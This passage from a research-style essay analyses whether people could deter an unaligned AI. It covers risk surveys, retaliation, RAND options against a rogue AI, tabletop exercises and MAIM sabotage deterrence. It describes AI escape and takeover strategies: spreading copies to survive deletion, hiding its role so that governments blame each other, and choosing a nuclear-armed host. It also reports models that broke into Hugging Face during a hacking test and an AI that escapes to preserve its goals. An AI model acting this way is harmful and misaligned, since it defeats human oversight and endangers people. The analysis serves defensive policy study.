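Estimates also depend on who is asked and how. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median probability of 5% and a mean of 16.2% to AI causing human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean of 50.5% on a slightly altered version of the question, which the audience at a public event at Harvard answered before the event began. People who choose to attend such an event are probably more worried than most. The question also combines extinction with disempowerment, so we can't tell how much of the 5% refers to people dying.

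*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives 5% as the average forecast on the prediction site Metaculus for extinction or near-extinction by 2100, as of March 2026. It also lists individual experts' estimates of AI doom, which range so widely, from zero to almost 100%, that the average mostly reflects who took part.

Deterrence depends on how likely an attack is to succeed if an AI attempts one. Even a perfect forecast of extinction would not give this probability by itself, because the forecast also includes the chance that a dangerous AI exists and the chance that it attacks. Suppose a forecaster gives AI-caused extinction a 1% chance and thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI will try. An attempt would then have a one-in-ten chance of success, well above the small holder's 1.1% threshold in the earlier model. An AI could therefore have a strong incentive to attack even when the forecast risk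 of extinction is low, particularly as it may not need to kill everyone to take over.

Forecasters have also underestimated the speed of AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* notes that both experts and superforecasters did so on three standard tests. If they still do, capable attackers may appear sooner than they expect. But faster progress could also bring better defences, so this mistake wouldn't necessarily make their extinction estimates too low.

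It is uncertain how much current AI adds to anyone's ability to cause an epidemic. In a randomised trial published in early 2026, 153 beginners attempted a series of laboratory tasks, some with AI help and some with only the internet. About 5% of those with AI and 7% of the others completed the central set, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although the AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial used models from mid-2025, and newer ones are considerably more capable. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI added safeguards to some of their models because they could not rule out that the models would give beginners meaningful help. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the median expert put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3%,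 rising to 1.5% if AI reached certain levels of ability. A toll of 100,000 is about one person in 80,000 worldwide, which is far short of collapse, but a government might make large concessions to prevent it.

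## What people could threaten in return

Governments would be more likely to make concessions to an AI that threatened the biosphere if they had nothing to threaten in return. People could threaten to cut an AI's power, destroy its hardware or take away what it owns. Whether such threats would restrain an unaligned AI depends on how much it stands to lose and how likely it thinks people are to act.

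### What retaliation needs

Retaliation requires a known opponent, something that opponent values, a way to strike back that still works after the first attack, and the will to use it. Nuclear powers usually have all of these, but people facing an AI might not.

Governments can be slow to identify even human attackers. After the letter attacks that killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI took almost seven years to name the man it held responsible. If the weapon is a disease, people may not know they were attacked. In 2025 American intelligence agencies still disagreed about whether Covid had come from an animal or a laboratory.

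An AI that doesn't fear death may still want to keep running, because it can't pursue its goals once it stops. *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* imagines an AI that has escaped from its developer after deciding that designing its own successor is too risky. The successor might not share its goals, so the AI has to survive to achieve them. The essay considers kill switches as leverage over it. Deletion would be a weaker threat against an AI that trusted its successors or had copies people couldn't reach.

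Some means of retaliation would survive almost any epidemic. Missile submarine crews, for example, spend months at sea, out of reach of infection. Cutting off electricity or searching computers is harder to guarantee, because it takes skilled people in many places, and the AI might have broken into the systems they would use.

People's will to retaliate against an AI is less doubtful than a government's in a nuclear war. A president whose cities are already in ruins gains nothing by destroying the enemy's, but people who disabled an AI after its first attack might prevent a second. They might still hesitate, because disabling the AI would also harm them.

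Retaliation would have to be very reliable to deter an AI that owns little. Threatening the 1% it already has would not do much, so people have to threaten what it expects to win. In the earlier example, where an attack had a one-in-five chance of success and did 10% damage, people needed about a 94% chance of finding the AI in time. Survivors would need the same chance of destroying it after a successful attack. If retaliation depends on four independent requirements, each would have to be met about 98.6% of the time. A 38% chance of retaliation would be enough to deter an AI that owned half the world, even if its attack had a 90% chance of success.

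### Three ways to reach machines everywhere

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, RAND, November 2025) considers three measures that the United States might be able to take alone, at short notice and with worldwide effect. The paper assumes an AI that has spread around the world or soon will, poses a catastrophic threat and can run without human maintainers. This is close to the worst case, because people can no longer count on the AI breaking down without them.

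| Measure | Likely effect on the AI | Harm to people |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions in space | Highly uncertain | Massive damage to power and communications, with a risk of nuclear war |
| Global internet shutdown | Might slow its spread and coordination, but would not remove it | Severe disruption to industry, finance and public safety |
| Specialised AI that competes with it or hunts it down | More promising than the others, but speculative | Less direct damage, though people might lose control of the new AI |

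An electromagnetic pulse can damage electronics across a wide area, but buildings weaken it, and those housing large data centres may weaken it especially well. Nobody can find out how well a pulse would work without setting one off. A worldwide effect would take a great many warheads, and to other nuclear powers it would look like the start of a nuclear attack. Vermeer adds that the pulse would have to damage the AI more than it damaged people's ability to keep fighting. If the AI had shielded robots or good backups, it might recover before people did.

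The internet has no single off switch. It can route traffic around damage, and the organisations that run it are spread across many countries and would have to act together to shut it down. Some of the services people rely on to use it exist mainly for convenience, so a capable AI might manage without them. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

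Vermeer considers two kinds of specialised AI. One would copy itself onto the computers the rogue AI was using and take up their capacity. The other would find the rogue AI and delete it, but to succeed it might need so much independence that people could no longer control it. It could openly use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to use whatever computers it could find. This advantage would be largest in Christiano's 1% setting, where people own nearly all the hardware.

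Vermeer concludes that existing tools may not work against an AI that has already spread worldwide, so he urges governments to plan together before a crisis and to focus mainly on preventing one. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a particular data centre, and attempts to deter, coerce or persuade the AI, though he thinks both are probably critical to an overall strategy. He expects local measures to do less collateral damage when people know which machines to target. His findings therefore have little bearing on an AI whose location people know.

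### Why people would be hurt too

If people retaliated by cutting the power, they would stop water pumps, hospitals and food deliveries as well as computers, so they would again suffer harms that machines do not. This asymmetry could be worse after an epidemic, because weakened people would depend even more on communications and on whatever machines still worked.

This makes a broad threat hard to believe. Suppose the survivors of an attack could halve the AI's chance of taking what they had left by shutting down power and communications over a wide area, but would lose half of it themselves by doing so. They would be better off going ahead only if they thought the AI otherwise had more than a 67% chance of taking the rest. If they could get the same effect by shutting down only the AI's own machines, and lose only a tenth of what they had left, that threshold would fall to about 18%.

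Over a longer period, people have an advantage, because all computers need electricity and roughly 700 million people already live without it. A long blackout would kill many people in cities, but humanity could outlast one more easily than an AI that relied on the public grid. An AI with its own power supply would lose much less.

People could make the threat more believable by preparing to live without the systems they might have to shut down. Manual controls, local food stores and radios that don't need the internet would make a shutdown less harmful to people. These preparations would help in an ordinary blackout even if no AI ever attacked.

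### Working out who attacked

RAND has tested how officials might respond to an attack they can't explain. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, held over two months beginning in spring 2025. Current or former American officials filled 17 of the 50 places across the four runs, and analysts from RAND and elsewhere filled the rest. The participants played senior members of the National Security Council advising the president.

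Each run lasted two hours. In the first part, a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure has killed 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupted the rest of the country. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learn that the attackers are AI agents that nobody controls. The agents have spread around the world and begun to take over factories. They don't communicate, and their motives are unknown.

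Participants focused mainly on who was responsible, because each possible culprit called for a different response. If it was China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to prevent Chinese moves elsewhere, such as around Taiwan. If it was terrorists, they wanted a broad coalition, preferably including China. If it was a rogue AI, they thought they would need China's rapid help to lock down networks. The United States could hardly prepare to fight China and work closely with it at the same time.

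An AI that hides its part in an attack may escape punishment and also lead people to blame each other. They may then retaliate against governments whose help they need, and use up their weapons and goodwill before they discover the mistake. The AI wouldn't have to forge evidence for this to happen, since rivals already suspect each other.

The designers created this uncertainty by withholding the culprit's identity in the first part of the exercise, so it is not surprising that participants wanted to know it. Their preferred responses were incompatible, which is a more useful finding. Participants also thought some steps were worth taking whoever was responsible, such as strengthening the defences of vital systems and isolating data centres that the attacker might have entered.

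In the second part, the groups knew the AI was responsible and all wanted to strike back, but none was sure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulses. They also wanted to understand what the AI was trying to achieve, which is essential for deterrence because people can't threaten what an opponent values without knowing what it is. Participants asked for backup systems, a private channel to Beijing about rogue AI, and ways to deter other states from exploiting the crisis.

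In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its own models had attacked another organisation. *Red Kraken*, an article from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes how the models got onto the internet during a test of their hacking abilities and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. They did so to complete the test.

Here the developer named its own models as the attackers, but the case is weak evidence about whether people could identify a hidden adversary. The models were pursuing a test objective, and nothing suggests that they had planned to stay hidden for years. OpenAI could examine its own systems, but perhaps nobody could examine an AI that had escaped. A careful adversary would probably also try to leave few traces. But an attack that killed many people would attract far more investigators than a website break-in.

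### A few data centres or thousands of machines

People could threaten an AI that needs a few large data centres by shutting them down. Such sites use as much power as a town and are hard to conceal. Inspectors could visit them and engineers could disconnect them, and most of the harm to people would come from losing the services that run there.

A dispersed AI is harder to threaten because it can lose most of its copies and continue. Suppose people have a 99% chance of finding and deleting any given copy. An AI with one copy would have a 1% chance of survival. With 100 copies, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one survived, and with 1,000, survival would be almost certain. These figures assume that people find each copy independently, but identical copies may share a weakness, so a tool that finds one might find nearly all of them.

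An AI with one copy left on a rented server would still exist, but it might take years to recover its former strength. Machines scattered around the world exchange data much more slowly than machines in one building, and many ordinary computers are too weak to run a capable model. People could therefore threaten an AI's plans even if they couldn't threaten its existence. That would matter to an AI that was impatient or expected people to be better prepared next time, but a patient one might simply hide.

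| | A state | An AI in a few large data centres | An AI on many scattered machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people find it? | Yes | Yes, if somebody inspects the right sites | Perhaps only some of it |
| What can they threaten? | Its people, territory and industry | Most of its computing power | Its growth, but perhaps not its survival |
| What might a strike cost them? | A war | The services running at those sites | Power and communications over wide areas |

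People can also lose leverage over an AI's developer. RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes a scenario in which criminals misuse a government-backed AI model called FlowGPT. In the second part, an equally capable rival model appears that has few safety constraints and is free for anyone to download. The government had some leverage over FlowGPT, but it loses that leverage when the rival appears. An unaligned AI that had spread beyond its developer would pose a similar problem, since pressure on the developer wouldn't affect the copies.

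An AI might do most of its work in large data centres and keep spare copies elsewhere. People could then punish an attack by disabling the data centres, but they couldn't be sure of ending the danger, because the copies might survive. The threat might still be enough to deter an AI that held a great deal of computing power in those data centres. An AI with little computing power that had already moved to scattered machines would be harder to deter, though it would have given up some power by moving.

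### Sabotage as a deterrent between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which treats data centres as targets. If one country tries to build a superintelligence to dominate the others, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds. Each government expects this, so none has much reason to try.

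Rivals could begin with spying and secret sabotage, then move to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They regard this form of deterrence as the default because governments can already spy on and sabotage each other's projects without a treaty. No government would tolerate a rival that was about to dominate it or lose control of a dangerous AI.

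They also suggest ways to keep the standoff stable. Governments would make clear how they would respond to each kind of provocation, build large data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacked an ordinary commercial service by mistake. They would also agree not to fortify AI projects, much as the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences in 1972 to keep both sides vulnerable. Because an AI in an exposed data centre can be attacked, this rule would preserve people's leverage over the AI as well as over the rival government.

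Critics doubt that the scheme would work even between states. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests it against seven conditions for deterrence. The unwanted action must require a state to cross a line, and rivals must be able to state that line clearly and see when the state crosses it. They must be able and willing to carry out their threat. The threatened harm must outweigh what the state hopes to gain, and the state must respond to what it stands to gain and lose.

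MIRI thinks the line is the weakest part. Hendrycks has suggested fully automated AI research as an example, but companies automate their research gradually, so a government could get very close to the line without clearly crossing it. By the time thousands of AIs were improving themselves, rivals might have little time to react. Inspections would help, but governments would need to threaten each other to get them, and without inspections they couldn't judge when to carry out that threat.

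MIRI also argues that sabotage would delay a project without stopping it. Developers can return to a saved version of a damaged model, and their hardware may be spread across many sites. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear equipment, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have. In exercises the essay describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both continued more slowly. A government that thought its survival was at stake might accept a delay, and its rivals would then have to threaten a wider war.

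Delay would still be useful if people spent the extra time on alignment and protection. But it is a weak deterrent, because the state can still hope to finish the project. MIRI would therefore set the threshold earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres, where governments could see more and intervene sooner. This would also delay some of AI's other benefits.

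AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) concentrates on what rivals can see. Chips and data centres are visible, but new algorithms may matter as much. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with its R1 model, which had cost much less than leading American models. A government may miss a breakthrough and act too late, or mistake a commercial project for a bid to dominate and start a needless conflict. A government that expects to be misread in this way may strike first. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point also argues that great powers probably would not recognise the critical threshold before superintelligence arrived.

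*Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missile attack would remain, which would be dangerously unstable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly holds that stability depends on each side having enough visibility into the other and enough ability to sabotage it. Replying to critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) repeat the claim that no superpower would stay passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into a lasting advantage. MIRI also accepts this claim. Threats of sabotage may therefore be likely even if they don't produce stable deterrence.

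### An AI with no state

A threat of sabotage works on a government because the government owns the project, knows where it is and can call it off. The government also has cities, industries and citizens to protect. An unaligned AI that has escaped from its developer has no cities or citizens, and people may not know where the computers it runs on are. They might be able to destroy only some of those computers, which would usually belong to somebody else.

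Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want their scheme to prevent governments from recklessly building such an AI. They don't claim it would deter the AI itself. They rely on controls over chips and dangerous models to keep both from rogue actors. They warn that an escaped AI could copy itself to scattered data centres and that people might never regain control, so their plan requires sabotage before the AI escapes.

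They also say that deterrence requires rational actors. An AI that plans carefully might respond to losses and gains more consistently than a government facing an election or a coup. People could also state their terms publicly and expect the AI to read them. The main difficulty is that people might not be able to see whether it was complying, or to do enough damage if it wasn't.

People could still threaten the governments that an AI depends on. If the AI was using data centres in one country, other countries could threaten to disable them unless that country shut it down. The host government would then have a reason to search its networks, and it could probably disconnect the machines with less damage than outsiders would do. But the threat would work only if somebody had traced the AI to that country. An AI that could choose its host would have reason to prefer a nuclear power, which others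 would hesitate to attack.
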